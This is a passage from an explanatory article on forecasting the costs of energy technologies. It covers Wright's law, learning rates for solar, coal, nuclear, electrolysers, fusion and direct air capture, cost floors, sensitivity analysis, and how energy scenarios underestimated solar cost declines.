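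Assigning these changes to broader causes, such as research, takes more judgement than applying the engineering formula. For example, the researchers credit changes in wafer area and silicon use to research, although factory experience may have helped with both. Separate evidence supports crediting research for gains in solar cell efficiency. *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet 2012) reports that university and government programmes produced 10 of 16 breakthroughs, and these laboratories had no large-scale production to learn from.

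Nemet (2006), in *Beyond the learning curve*, had already decomposed the cost decline in this way and found that learning from experience only weakly explained the most important changes. But the two studies disagree about plant size. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet attributes 46% of the decline to it, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%. Nemet let nearly all costs vary with plant size and did not separate out non-silicon materials. He also measured plant size in watts, so more efficient modules made a plant appear larger. Kavlak and colleagues count modules instead, so they don't credit efficiency gains to scale. The shares in a decomposition always add up to the whole decline, so a reader has to check the cost formula before relying on them.

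Regressions can also be used to compare the effects of research and production on costs. Yeh and Rubin describe a study by Jamasb of twelve power technologies between 1980 and 2001, in which research generally contributed more than learning by doing. But research spending and production tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, as they are in regressions that include production and time.

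### How design complexity can set the learning rate

A decomposition explains past cost changes in one technology. McNerney and colleagues (2011) proposed a model of why costs follow Wright's law and why learning rates differ. In the model, as Lafond and colleagues summarise it, engineers improve the parts of a product by trial and error, and complex designs improve more slowly because more parts have to change together.

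The simplest case is a product with one part, whose cost can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At each attempt, an engineer tries a design with a random cost in that range and keeps it only if it is cheaper than the current one. If the current cost is C, the attempt succeeds with probability C and a success saves C/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore C²/2, and the cost after t attempts is roughly 2/t when t is large. Progress slows because each success makes the next one less likely.

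Now suppose that changing one part forces changes in others, so that every attempt gives new random costs to d parts. The engineer keeps the new set only if its total cost is lower. Once costs are low, the probability of success is proportional to C^d and the average saving is proportional to C. The expected saving per attempt is then proportional to C^(d+1), which gives

C ∝ t^(−1/d)

If the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production, the result is Wright's law with b = 1/d. The learning rate is 50% when d is 1, 21% when it is 3, 13% when it is 5 and 7% when it is 10.

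In a real product, some parts have more connections than others. A part can improve through a change to itself or to any part that affects it, so its progress depends on whichever of these changes involves the fewest other parts. Eventually, the whole product improves only as fast as the part whose easiest change involves the most other parts.

The model gives a reason to expect faster progress in products that engineers can divide into independent modules. It is harder to use for forecasting, because someone would have to count the dependencies before knowing the learning rate, and research or new materials may lead to attempts unrelated to production. The model also allows every cost to fall towards zero.

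### When one part stops getting cheaper

Yeh and Rubin point out that some parts of a product's cost, such as raw materials and labour, may not fall with experience and may even rise. The total cost then falls at the average of the rates for its parts, weighted by each part's current share of the total.

Take a machine that costs $100. Components worth $80 have a learning rate of 20%, and materials worth $20 never get cheaper.

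| Doublings of cumulative production | Total cost | Share of materials | Fall at the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | $61 | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | $46 | 43% | 11% |
| 10 | $29 | 70% | 6% |
| 20 | $21 | 96% | 1% |

Over the first three doublings, the total falls by 16%, 15% and 14%. With ordinary noise in the data, an analyst could easily mistake this for a constant learning rate of about 15%. Extrapolating that rate to ten doublings gives a cost of $19, less than the cost of the materials alone.

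A part can also come to make up most of the total cost while getting much cheaper, if the other parts get cheaper faster. Between 1980 and 2012, according to Kavlak and colleagues, the cost of non-silicon materials in solar modules fell by 94%, while the cost of silicon fell by 99%. Non-silicon materials therefore rose from 32% of the total cost to 51%.

### Coal and the price of fuel

Coal power shows the same effect over more than a century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* divides the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into three parts:

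cost per kilowatt-hour = operation and maintenance + delivered coal price/(energy content × efficiency) + yearly construction payments/yearly output

Between 1902 and 1970, the total cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90%. Higher efficiency, meaning the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity, accounted for 55% of the drop. Another 26% came from running plants for more of their potential hours. Neither improvement could continue indefinitely. Average efficiency rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to about a third in the 1960s and has hardly changed since, and no plant can run for more hours than there are in a year.

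The price of coal, by contrast, had no clear trend over the whole period, and in a statistical test it was indistinguishable from a random walk with no drift. The paper attributes this to coal being a commodity. If traders could confidently predict a large change in its price, they would buy or sell until the opportunity for profit disappeared. This argument doesn't rule out slow changes, which better mining or growing scarcity could still cause.

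Under the formula, the cost of coal power cannot fall below the cost of its fuel. The paper's figures imply that coal power cost about 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 and that fuel made up a little under half of this. Even if plants had cost nothing to build or maintain, the electricity would have cost a little over 2 cents. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would lower the fuel cost by 23%, a small saving compared with that from the earlier tenfold gain in efficiency. The floor also rises and falls with the price of coal. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64%.

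Construction costs stopped falling for different reasons. The cost of building a kilowatt of capacity fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by the late 1980s. New laws required plants to control pollution, and the paper cites estimates that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. New plants also became smaller, which explains about half of the increase, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. A large part of the rise remains unexplained. Later plants were cleaner, so an experience curve that covers the whole period treats two different products as one.

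### Nuclear reactors and negative learning

Nuclear power is a well-known case in which costs rose as experience accumulated. At the National Academies workshop, the energy researcher Nebojsa Nakicenovic cited American and French reactors, along with the Lockheed TriStar airliner, as examples of negative learning or rising costs. A learning rate of −10% means that each doubling of cumulative production raises unit cost by 10%.

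Reactor costs may have risen for reasons other than the building of more reactors. Nordhaus's formula also applies when outside pressures, such as stricter safety rules or higher wages, raise costs. If these pressures raise costs by 3% a year instead of lowering them, and the other figures are the same as before, a technology with a true learning rate of 10% will appear to have one of −16%, because the pressures more than cancel the savings from learning.

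The history of reactor costs is therefore good evidence that cumulative production doesn't guarantee lower costs. To predict the cost of the next reactor, a forecaster also has to know which pressures raised costs and whether they will continue. Costs could start to fall if safety rules caused most of the increase and have stopped changing, but may keep rising if builders face new requirements with each project.

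### Which floors are real

The cost of wind power may also be close to a floor, as Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast showed. Baumgärtner (2025) adds in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* that wind costs will probably continue to differ by almost a factor of ten between countries because some have much better wind, while solar costs are likely to converge.

The cost floor for wind has weaker support than the one for coal. Thermodynamics sets the minimum amount of fuel a coal plant must burn for each unit of electricity. The wind floor depends on the observation that the costs of installation, permits and other equipment have not fallen so far. Developers might still find ways to cut these costs, and governments could simplify the permits.

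A forecaster can also set a floor too high by treating today's use of a material as a physical minimum. In 1980 the silicon in a solar module cost $10.88 per watt. A floor set at that level would have been ten times the cost of the entire module in 2012. Silicon became cheaper, manufacturers made wafers less than half as thick and wasted less silicon, and each wafer produced more power. Energy scenarios have included floors based on similar mistakes, and solar costs later fell below them.

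To defend a cost floor, a forecaster should show how little of an input the product could use and why the price of that input will not fall. The forecaster should also consider whether the input can be replaced altogether. A coal plant needs coal, but buyers of electricity can switch to another source, so the floor applies to coal power, not to electricity in general.

### Engineering estimates and simple trends

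Breaking costs into their components can show how much room for improvement remains. The yield of solar module production rose from 75% in 1980 to 95% in 2012, and perfect yield would lower the cost by only another 5%. Plant size, efficiency and materials offered more room for savings. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that solar costs fell so steadily because improvements came from many sources, so progress could continue when one slowed. Cost reductions in coal power had depended much more heavily on thermal efficiency.

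But knowing the causes does not necessarily improve a forecast. Baumgärtner argues that where decades of data exist, statistical models have predicted costs more accurately than the alternatives, including detailed engineering models. Researchers can also test a statistical model on past data, which is hard to do with an engineering estimate that depends on one group's judgement about future designs.

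Kavlak and colleagues calculated how much a module would cost if most of the variables in their formula improved by 25% from their 2012 values, yield rose to 100% and plants became ten times as large. The result was 44% of the 2012 cost, or about 48 cents per watt. By 2023, modules cost only about half that much, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures. The calculation was an illustration, not a forecast, but engineers who forecast costs have a similar problem because they have to name each improvement and estimate its size. A past trend already includes the effects of improvements that nobody had foreseen.

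Extrapolating a trend can produce physically impossible forecasts. The efficiency of coal plants rose more than tenfold in the industry's first 80 years. At that rate, it would have passed 100% around 2000, and plants would have produced more energy than their fuel contained. Hindcasts on data up to the early 1960s could not have revealed the problem, because the trend had held until then. A forecaster who starts from an extrapolated rate can use the cost formula to calculate how much each part would have to change for the rate to continue, then check whether physics, input prices and regulations allow those changes.

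## Choosing a rate for a technology with little cost history

No commercial fusion plant has run, so forecasters have no record of fusion costs to extrapolate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air have only a short record. Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, have a longer history, but most of the experience comes from the chlorine industry and from one type of machine. Forecasters who need a rate of cost decline for such technologies usually borrow it from something else.

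Rubin, Berghout and colleagues (2021), in *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies*, recommend a hybrid of engineering and extrapolation. Analysts first estimate what a commercial plant would cost if someone built it today. They then choose comparable technologies, borrow a learning rate, assume how many plants will follow, and work out how far errors in these choices could move the result. If the first plant costs C₁ and the learning rate is L, Wright's law gives the cost of the nth plant as

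Cₙ = C₁(1 − L)^(log₂ n)

The tenth plant comes after 3.3 doublings, so it costs 70% as much as the first at a learning rate of 10%, and a little under half as much at 20%.

The method is meant to estimate what a technology will really cost once it is mature, which Rubin and colleagues call a "what will" question. Many published costs for mature plants are instead answers to a "what if" question, because they assume an imagined plant that meets its designers' goals. Such figures can help engineers decide which goals matter most, but they mislead when an energy modeller uses them as predictions.

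### The cost of the first plant

Analysts start with the cost of equipment and construction and add contingencies for the expenses that usually appear as a project develops. Rubin and colleagues reproduce guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute and the US Department of Energy that base one of these contingencies on how far engineers have tested the process.

| Evidence behind the design | Addition to the cost of the process |
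|---|---|
| New concept with limited data | 40% or more |
| Laboratory bench tests | 30–70% |
| Small pilot plant | 20–35% |
| Full-sized modules have run | 5–20% |
| Commercial use | 0–10% |

The guidelines propose adding a further contingency of up to 20% for the first plant that combines new components, because problems often appear only when the parts run together. This allowance shrinks with later plants and disappears after the fifth. For a wholly new process that has $100 million of equipment and has only been tested at bench scale, the two contingencies give a first-plant cost of $130 million to $190 million. An analyst who wants a low starting cost can choose the bottom of each range and still follow the guidelines, or can describe a large bench test as a small pilot.

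First plants also tend to have spare equipment that later ones do without. Early sulphur scrubbers at coal plants often had a spare absorber. If an analyst leaves this equipment out of the initial cost estimate because a mature plant would not need it, and then applies a learning rate, the forecast counts the same savings twice. The second plant may cost more than the first, because engineers have to redesign whatever failed. An experience curve that starts falling at the first unit omits this possible increase.

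Rubin and colleagues consider first-plant cost estimates most appropriate once a technology has reached a large pilot plant or full-scale testing. Fusion has not reached that stage. *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties* (Nawal, Lux and colleagues, 2024) explains that early fusion estimates typically rely on comparisons with existing technologies, which makes them highly uncertain. In such cases the forecaster takes both the starting cost and the learning rate from other technologies.

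### Which technologies are comparable

Published learning rates vary widely even for a single technology, so a modeller who can choose both the comparable technology and the study can justify a very wide range of forecasts. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce a review in which estimates run from 10% to 47% for solar power and from −11% to 32% for onshore wind. After five doublings, a cost that follows the lowest solar estimate is 14 times as high as one that follows the highest.

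Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, offer a more disciplined way to choose a rate. They reviewed published rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by how complex their designs are and how much they need to be customised. Solar panels, for example, are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and customised. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, complexity slows the fall in costs because engineers cannot easily simulate or test a very complex technology in a laboratory. This agrees with the model in which a product improves more slowly when many parts have to change together. Customisation matters because a builder who adapts each plant to its site or user has fewer chances to repeat the same work.

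A modeller who uses the typology has to justify the comparison, and cannot give a fusion plant the learning rate of a solar panel just because both are clean energy technologies. But Malhotra and Schmidt devised the typology to explain rates that other researchers had already published, for only 12 technologies, so its success in explaining them is weak evidence that it can predict the rate of a new one. Placing a new technology in the typology also takes judgement, because a design that exists only on paper can look simpler and more standard than the finished plant.

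Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023), in *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization*, applied the typology to machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They asked experts how complex each main component was and how much customisation it needed, then used the answers to assign each one a learning rate. Earlier forecasters had applied a learning rate from some other low-carbon technology to the whole machine. The 2023 study then simulated the total cost of three designs many times, varying the inputs. *Unlocking the economic potential of Direct Air Capture technology* (2025) also builds its learning curves component by component, for four capture processes.

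In the preliminary results of Sievert and colleagues, the novel components had the fastest learning. As equipment gets cheaper, running costs make up more of the total, and the cost of capture depends more on the price of renewable energy. They judged it unlikely that any of the three designs would cost less than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, even when removing billions of tonnes.

The first-plant cost matters so much here because estimates of the current cost, their starting point, ran from $300 to $3,000 per tonne. No plausible learning rate could make up for not knowing which end of that range is right. If the whole cost had a learning rate of 15%, getting from $300 to $100 would take about seven doublings of cumulative capacity, or roughly hundredfold growth. Getting from $3,000 to $100 would take about 21 doublings, or roughly two-millionfold growth.

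### Electrolysis and the production that counts

Forecasters can agree on a learning rate and still disagree about which production it applies to. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) show this with electrolysers in *The structure of technological learning*. They assume a learning rate of 20% for the stack, the part that splits water, in line with the rates Malhotra and Schmidt found for modular, mass-manufactured products in their review.

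Companies sell two main types of electrolyser stack. Alkaline stacks use fairly cheap materials such as nickel. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium, and their manufacturers use different machinery and suppliers. The world has about 24 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers, of which about 1 GW are PEM. If experience with either type lowers the cost of both, the next doubling of experience for PEM requires about 24 GW of new electrolysers of either type, but if only experience with PEM lowers its cost, the doubling requires about 1 GW of new PEM electrolysers.

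At a 20% learning rate, a cost halves when cumulative production grows 8.6-fold. The table shows Atouife and Jenkins's calculations for Western PEM stacks, which start at $600 per kilowatt.

| Target cost per kilowatt | Both types learn together | PEM learns separately |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | About $60 billion of spending on stacks | About $3 billion and 9 GW |
| $100 | Over $890 billion and 6,180 GW | About $41 billion and 287 GW |

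PEM stacks get cheaper faster in a forecast that gives them their own learning curve than in one where they share a curve with alkaline stacks, because the smaller PEM base doubles more quickly. If total capacity reaches 100 GW, half of it PEM, a shared curve makes both types 37% cheaper. Separate curves make PEM stacks 72% cheaper and alkaline stacks only 22% cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins find that PEM stacks eventually become cheaper than Western alkaline stacks with separate curves, but not with a shared one. A company that sells PEM stacks therefore has a reason to prefer separate curves.

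The comparison uses a 20% learning rate in both cases to isolate the effect of the structure, but this is hard to defend as a description of one industry, because a learning rate depends on which production is counted. Suppose PEM capacity grew from 1 to 9 GW, the cost of a PEM stack halved, and nobody built any alkaline electrolysers. An analyst who counted only PEM would find a learning rate of about 20%, while one who counted all electrolysers would see growth from 24 to 32 GW and find a rate of over 80%. A modeller who borrows a rate should therefore count production the same way its source did. If solar's learning rate is based on panels of every kind, applying it to one kind of electrolyser changes the method.

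Geography raises the same problem. Chinese alkaline stacks are much cheaper than Western ones, and trade barriers could stop manufacturers from learning from each other. Each region would then have to pay for its own cost decline, and reaching a given cost everywhere would take more total production and spending.

Stacks also make up less than half of the cost of building an electrolysis plant. The rest goes on surrounding equipment, such as compressors and tanks, and on design, permits and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a slower learning rate of 10% for these items. Such learning is arguably mostly local, since it depends on workers, rules and competition in each country. For example, installing rooftop solar panels still costs far more in the United States than in Germany or Australia. But international engineering firms carry experience across borders, and suppliers can sell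 the stack and its surrounding equipment as one standard package.

Under the research firm BloombergNEF's deployment forecast for 2030, American costs for these items would be about $215 per kilowatt higher if learning is local than if it is global. In China, where these costs are already low, the choice between local and global learning makes almost no difference. For an American plant that runs at half its capacity, the modeling choices about stacks and the rest of the plant can together change the cost of hydrogen by about $0.75 per kilogram. Hydrogen made from natural gas costs only about $1 per kilogram in the United States. The structure of the curve could therefore determine whether a forecast shows clean hydrogen to be competitive, yet many published forecasts use a single global curve without testing another.

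### How much will anyone build?

By 2024, developers had announced 520 GW of electrolysis projects, but only 20 GW had reached a final investment decision. Starting from 24 GW, with shared learning at 20%, building all the announced projects would make stacks 63% cheaper, while building only those with a final decision would make them 18% cheaper. The two forecasts use the same learning rate and starting cost, and differ only in how much of the announced capacity the forecaster expects to be built.

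The assumption can also be circular. In the model, costs fall only if developers build these plants, but developers will build most of them only if costs fall. A forecaster who takes deployment from a government target may be using a figure that officials chose because they expected costs to fall.

Costs may also rise. Atouife and Jenkins take their starting costs from BloombergNEF's 2024 survey of electrolyser prices, subtitled *Rising Costs, Glitchy Tech*. Wright's law with a positive learning rate cannot produce a rise, because cumulative production never shrinks. If a new survey raised the starting cost by 50%, returning to the old level at a 20% learning rate would take 1.8 doublings of cumulative production. For PEM, that means building about 2.5 GW on its own curve or about 60 GW on the shared curve.

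### The learning rates inside fusion forecasts

Researchers have published cost projections for fusion for decades, often without stating the learning rate their projections require. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from 56 studies and calculates the learning rates they imply. It covers magnetic designs, which hold hot fuel in place with magnets; inertial designs, which compress small fuel pellets, usually with lasers; and magneto-inertial designs, which combine features of both.

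For magnetic fusion designs, the average projected construction cost is $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth, a ratio of 0.48. Ten plants is 3.3 doublings from one, so each doubling of the number built must multiply the cost by 0.48^(1/3.3), or about 0.80, which is a learning rate of about 20%. Böhnlein and colleagues repeated this calculation 10,000 times with costs drawn at random from the range of published estimates. The average learning rate was 19.5% for magnetic designs, 30% for inertial designs and 20.7% for magneto-inertial ones. Historical learning rates for fission plants run from 2% to 15%, and in some countries costs rose. Böhnlein and colleagues conclude that the rates implied for fusion are infeasible.

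The evidence is weaker for inertial and magneto-inertial fusion because the literature contained no first-plant costs for either. The researchers instead took the magnetic figure and added 30% for inertial designs and 50% for magneto-inertial designs to account for immaturity. Raising the first-plant cost without changing the tenth-plant cost raises the learning rate. Without these additions, the average rate would be about 24% for inertial designs, still well above fission's, but only about 10% for magneto-inertial designs, which is within fission's range.

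The first-plant costs behind the magnetic estimate include outliers for ITER, the international experimental reactor, and CFETR, a Chinese device. Each calculation also pairs a first-plant cost with a tenth-plant cost that may come from a different study, so it can produce a rate that nobody assumed. If the two costs are drawn independently from the distributions that Böhnlein and colleagues fitted, about two-thirds of the implied rates lie between 4% and 31%. The average is reasonable evidence of optimism in the literature as a whole, but it does not show that any particular study was unreasonable.

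The cost of a tenth fusion plant depends more on where fusion would fall in fission's range than on the gap between 19.5% and the top of that range. Starting from $12,592 per kilowatt, the tenth plant would cost about $6,100 per kilowatt at the implied rate of 19.5%, $7,300 at 15% and $11,800 at 2%.

Many studies compare the cost of a first plant with that of an "nth" plant without defining n. If costs halve by the nth plant, the learning rate is 29% when n is 4 but only 10% when n is 100. A developer who doesn't specify n can therefore make the same promised reduction look ambitious or modest. Financing assumptions allow similar freedom. When Böhnlein and colleagues lowered the cost of capital from 7% to 5% or 3%, the cost of electricity fell by 19% to 38%, about as much as from one or two doublings at a 20% learning rate.

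Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, describe optimistic industry and investor reports that forecast electricity from the first commercial fusion plants at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, falling to $60 to $100 after much more building and learning. The reports cite high-temperature superconductors, which make stronger magnets possible, and fast past learning in similar advanced materials. Fusion plants would also contain many repeated parts, such as magnet modules, laser units and capacitor banks, which a factory could make in volume. Fission is a less suitable comparison for these parts than for the buildings around them.

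Developers also expect to build many plants. Nuclear News (2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a first plant of 400 megawatts in Virginia in the early 2030s and wants to deploy "thousands" more. The midpoints of the industry's two price ranges imply a fall from $175 to $80. This would take about 11 plants at a learning rate of 20% and about 170 at 10%, still far fewer than thousands. A slow learning rate is therefore compatible with cheap fusion in the long run, if someone pays for well over a hundred plants while they are still too expensive.

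### Combining the uncertainties

The costing standard that Woodruff and colleagues extended divides a fusion plant into standard accounts, so that analysts can compare designs item by item. The extension treats the cost of an item as uncertain for three reasons:

C = C₀ × U(materials) × U(maturity) × U(learning)

C₀ is the engineer's estimate, and each U is a random multiplier. The materials multiplier reflects price swings and uncertainty about the grade of material. The maturity multiplier has a wider spread for a concept on paper than for a product on sale. To see how much the learning rate varies, the analyst fits an experience curve to data, then refits it to many random resamples of the same data. A computer draws the multipliers thousands of times and adds up the accounts each time, which gives a range for the whole plant's cost.

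Suppose typical errors are a factor of 1.2 for materials, 1.5 for maturity and 1.3 for learning. If the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 1.7, because high and low errors partly cancel. If they all fall in the same direction, it is 2.3. The errors may well be correlated, since an immature design is likely to need unusual materials and to be hard to standardise, so a modeller who assumes independence may report too narrow a range.

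The resampling also leaves out the largest doubt, which is whether fusion will share the learning rate of the product that supplied the data. Fusion has no production record, so the data must come from another product, and resampling them shows only how precisely that product's learning rate has been measured. To include the doubt about fusion, an analyst could draw the rate from several candidate technologies, including ones that grew more expensive.

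Woodruff and colleagues use a technology's immaturity mainly to widen the range around its expected cost, whereas Rubin and colleagues add contingencies that raise the expected cost itself. Experience with large projects favours raising it. In the United States, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment was cancelled because its costs rose so much, even though outsiders had checked the early estimates. Later reviews found that planners had severely underestimated the difficulty of making its novel parts. Some British fusion planners now use reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate according to how far costs overran in similar past projects. Because no fusion plant has been finished, they must borrow this correction from other fields too, using fission plants, space missions, transport projects and large scientific facilities as the reference class.

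### Asking experts

Forecasters can ask experts instead of borrowing a rate, since experts may foresee a breakthrough that past trends don't show. Gambhir and colleagues note that in 2007 the US National Research Council recommended formal expert elicitations to help the Department of Energy decide which research to fund.

Baumgärtner's case for statistical models applies only to technologies with a long record. For new technologies there is less to compare, and the available cases show no consistent bias that a forecaster could simply correct. Gambhir and colleagues find that the prominent forecasting methods, taken together, overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind in the decade before 2021. They suspect that forecasters paid too little attention to the conditions around a technology, such as whether governments created a market for it and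 whether the public accepted it.

Specialists in a new technology may also share its developers' optimism. Böhnlein and colleagues think excessive optimism among experts probably influenced the fusion projections they collected. Surveying more experts from the same group would narrow the apparent uncertainty without removing this bias.

Asking about the machine rather than its future cost, as in the interviews about air capture, may reduce this problem. An engineer who is too hopeful about the price of captured carbon may still know which components have to be redesigned for each site. Other engineers can check that answer now, without the long wait needed to check a cost forecast for 2050.

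## How energy scenarios respond to assumed costs

Most energy models search for the cheapest mix of technologies that meets a given demand for energy and, often, a limit on emissions. The modeller enters a cost for each technology. Gambhir and colleagues point out that changing these assumed costs therefore changes both the mix and the total bill. The two can change by very different amounts. Suppose a model can meet demand with solar power at $50 per megawatt-hour or gas power at $49. It will use only gas. If the modeller lowers the solar cost by 4%, to $48, the model will use only solar, but the total bill will fall by just 2%.

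Large models switch between technologies less abruptly, partly because modellers add other limits. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy with the simulation-based integrated assessment* (2017) notes that models often cap the share of solar and wind power, for example at 30%, or add a cost for integrating them into the grid. Once solar and wind reach the cap, cheaper panels lower costs but cannot raise the combined share.

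Some modellers fix the path of costs in advance. Others build in an experience curve, so that a technology gets cheaper as the model deploys more of it, and the lower cost leads to further deployment. Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget*, describe plans to do both, starting with official projections of technological change and adding learning later.

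When building a technology lowers its cost, energy models can produce opposite results from the same data. Suppose a new technology costs $100 per unit, an established one costs $60, and the new one has a learning rate of 20%. The new technology catches up once its cumulative production has grown about fivefold. A model that minimises cost one year at a time will never build it, while one that minimises cost over the whole century may build it early at a loss and then build as much as it can. If the modeller adds a floor cost of $65, neither model will build it unless an emissions limit requires it. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, explain that modellers impose floor costs and growth limits to stop new technologies from taking over implausibly fast, but have little evidence for the values they choose.

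### Testing which assumption matters

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, which is easy to understand but misses interactions between inputs. Suppose a forecaster starts with a learning rate of 10% and two doublings of cumulative production, which lower a cost to 81% of its initial level. Raising the learning rate to 20% makes the final cost 21% lower than this first forecast, and raising the number of doublings to eight makes it 47% lower. Multiplying these two separate effects would suggest that making both changes lowers the cost by 58%. The actual reduction is 79%, because faster learning matters more when production grows more.

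A Monte Carlo simulation, like the ones behind the fusion estimates, runs the model thousands of times, drawing all the inputs at random for each run. The results show how likely different outcomes are, such as one scenario costing less than another.

To find which input drives the spread of results, analysts can calculate variance-based indices, also known as Sobol indices. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

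S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the first-order index of an input X, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as X changes. The total index also includes the variance from X's interactions with other inputs, so a large gap between the two indices means that one-at-a-time tests would miss important interactions.

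In a forecast of the logarithm of a cost, for example, the starting level might have a standard deviation of 0.4, a factor of about 1.5, and the annual decline a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two are independent, the variance after τ years is 0.16 + (0.03τ)². The starting level then accounts for 64% of the variance after ten years but only 16% after thirty, so better data on today's cost would improve the ten-year forecast much more than the thirty-year one.

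### What scenarios assumed about solar power

Integrated assessment models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on them for many of its scenarios. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios from nine modelling teams. In these scenarios, the investment cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every case. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, an annual decline of 2.6% lowers a cost by 23%, while an annual decline of 15% lowers it by 80%.

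Way and colleagues found that projected costs were too high even in scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Projections by the International Energy Agency had the same bias. The modellers fairly distinguish projections, which describe what would follow from certain policies, from predictions, but this distinction doesn't explain the gap between projected and actual costs. A 2010 forecast that simply applied Wright's law came much closer to the actual cost in 2020.

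Henze, in *The Implications of Technical Change for Climate Policy and Decarbonization Scenarios*, lists low learning rates and unfounded floor costs among six causes of such errors. He also notes that nobody can tell whether a particular constraint affected a result without running the model. The cost projections alone are not enough. A decline of 2.6% a year, for example, could reflect a learning rate of 20% with cumulative production growing by about 8.5% a year, or a learning rate of only about 5% with production growing by 44% a year, the average for solar output over three decades.

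One American case isolates the effect of deployment. Gimon and Aggarwal (2015) describe a 2014 cost review for electricity planners in the western United States. The review used learning rates in line with history but assumed too little deployment. By the end of 2014, the cost of home solar systems had already fallen to the level the review projected for 2020.

Way and colleagues also collected the floor costs that modellers had imposed on solar systems. The table gives some of them per kilowatt of capacity, in 2020 dollars.

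| Model and year | Floor cost | Observed cost that year |
|---|---|---|
| ReMIND-R, 2011 | $853 | $4,007 |
| POLES, 2014 (higher of two floors) | $2,626 | $2,393 |
| REMIND, 2015 | $656 | $1,823 |
| GCAM, 2017 | $1,995 | $1,432 |
| REMIND, 2020 | $491 | $883 |

The POLES and GCAM floors were already above the observed cost when researchers reported them. The 2011 floor was much lower. If learning applies only to the part of the cost above the floor, this floor would initially have slowed the decline by about a fifth, far too little to reduce it from 15% a year to 2.6%. In models with low floors, slow learning or low deployment probably held back the decline more than the floors did.

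Baumgärtner and Farmer (November 2026) give 2023 costs that add up to $560 to $1,160 per kilowatt for a complete solar system, depending on the country. The lower end is below REMIND's 2015 floor. If costs had fallen from their 2011 level at the average scenario's rate of 2.6% a year, a system would have cost about $2,900 per kilowatt in 2023. Even at 6% a year, faster than in any of the 2,905 scenarios, it would have cost about $1,900 per kilowatt.

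### The estimated saving from a fast transition

Way and colleagues estimated what the world's energy would cost if clean technologies kept following their past trends. They specified how much of each technology the world would deploy rather than searching for the cheapest mix. They then forecast the resulting costs and summed them to 2070. This avoids the feedback that makes other models unstable, but it means the study assumes deployment and forecasts only costs.

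The model has 14 components: coal, oil and gas used directly, seven ways of generating electricity, two kinds of battery, electrolysers and the electricity grid. Together these cover about 90% of the energy that consumers use today. In every scenario, the supply of useful energy (the heat, motion and light that people get from fuel or electricity) grows by 2% a year.

For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, they used a version of Wright's law with random shocks:

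ln C(t) − ln C(t−1) = −b[ln x(t) − ln x(t−1)] + u(t) + 0.19u(t−1)

Here C is unit cost, x is cumulative production and b is the Wright exponent. The shock u(t) is random, and part of each shock carries over into the next year. Way and colleagues estimated b and the size of the shocks from each technology's own record, and allowed for error in the estimate of b. They assumed that fossil fuel prices fluctuate around a long-run average, because inflation-adjusted prices are close to what they were 140 years ago. They ran their Monte Carlo simulation 100,000 times, using 666 random values in each run.

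They then converted future costs into present values with a discount rate, which sets how much less a later dollar counts. A dollar spent in thirty years counts as 66 cents at a rate of 1.4%, but only 23 cents at 5%.

| Scenario | Fossil fuels | Expected cost at 1.4% | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transition | Phased out by about 2050 | $195 trillion | $88 trillion |
| Slow transition | Phased out by about 2070 | $202 trillion | $92 trillion |
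| No transition | Remain dominant | $207 trillion | $94 trillion |

These totals exclude damage from climate change. In the simulations, total energy costs drop in the early 2030s, as cheap renewables replace fossil fuels in power generation and light vehicles. Because costs fall this early, a high discount rate counts less against the transition than it would if the benefits came late. A higher rate shrinks the expected saving, but the saving stays positive up to about 25%. At any reasonable discount rate, the fast transition has roughly an 80% chance of costing less than no transition.

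The University of Oxford's *Decarbonising the energy system by 2050 could save trillions* (2022), a press release about a study by Way and colleagues, gives the expected saving as "at least $12 trillion". That is the study's average result at a discount rate of 1.4%. At 5%, the saving is less than half as large, and there is about a one-in-five chance of no saving. Way and colleagues defend their estimates as lower bounds because they made cautious assumptions about clean energy, such as that grid costs never fall. Those assumptions suggest the average may be too low, but they do not make $12 trillion a minimum.

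The choice of baseline also raises the estimated savings. In the scenario with no transition, clean energy grows very slowly for decades, even though solar and wind power are already cheap in many places and buyers would probably choose more of them without any new policy. The fast transition saves about $7 trillion compared with the slow one at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about $4 trillion at 5%.

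Way and colleagues also changed some of their assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
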